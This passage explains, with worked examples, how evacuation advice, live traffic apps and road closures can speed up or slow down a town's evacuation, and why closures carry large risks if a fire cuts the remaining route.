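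Officials who expect only a third of people to listen could tell everybody to take the back road. If they are right, 10 cars a minute take it and the evacuation follows the plan. If two thirds obey, 20 cars a minute head for a road that can carry only 10. The queue reaches 300 cars, and the last driver who obeyed reaches safety at minute 85, far later than if officials had said nothing.

### When more information makes things worse

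Information about queues helps when people would otherwise all do the same thing. As the last section showed, it gets the last car in the 1,200-car town to safety five minutes sooner if everyone would otherwise have taken the highway from habit.

Live traffic information does harm when people's habits already spread the traffic well. If a third of the drivers always take the back road, the total evacuation time is 42,000 car-minutes. An app that shows these drivers how fast the highway still is would draw them onto it early in the evacuation, and the total would rise to the equilibrium level of 47,250 car-minutes. Each driver who follows the app would save time by switching, but the drivers behind them would lose more.

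Telling people about a road they do not know has the same effect as opening it. If the valley road were an unmarked track that only a few people used, an app that recommended it to everyone would delay the last of 10,000 cars from minute 110 to minute 114. With 3,000 cars, the same advice would get the last one out 2.5 minutes sooner.

This gives officials a reason not to publicize some roads, but people who do not know about the valley road cannot use it if fire blocks the ridge road.

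### If the forecast is wrong

Any closure carries the same danger. Suppose officials close the valley road during an evacuation of 10,000 cars, and a fire cuts the ridge road at minute 30. The bypass, which takes 10 cars a minute, is then the only way out. The last of the remaining 7,000 cars is safe at minute 740, unless the fire reaches them first. With the valley road open, the last car would have been safe at about minute 117.

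The closure saves four minutes if the forecast is right and adds more than ten hours if it is wrong. Judged by average completion time, it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the ridge road is below about 1 in 160. This measure still understates the danger, because people stuck in a fire risk injury and death as well as delay.

Seekircher's check for connections that must stay open ensures that everybody has a way out on the map, but this risk remains where there is only one, because a fire or a flood could cut it. Officials could test each barrier against several possible paths of the hazard and reject any barrier that would leave a neighbourhood with a single exit under any of those paths.

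Officials can also choose closures that are easy to undo. If they reopen the valley road the moment the fire cuts the ridge road, the last car reaches safety at about minute 113. That requires either a barrier that drivers can move themselves or an officer at the barrier who hears about the fire at once and has a way out.

How much risk is acceptable depends on what the closure achieves. A saving of four minutes justifies hardly any, but closing the short ramp in front of the narrow bridge saves more than nine hours. Officials should still be able to reopen the ramp, because if the back road fails, two cars a minute over the bridge are better than none.
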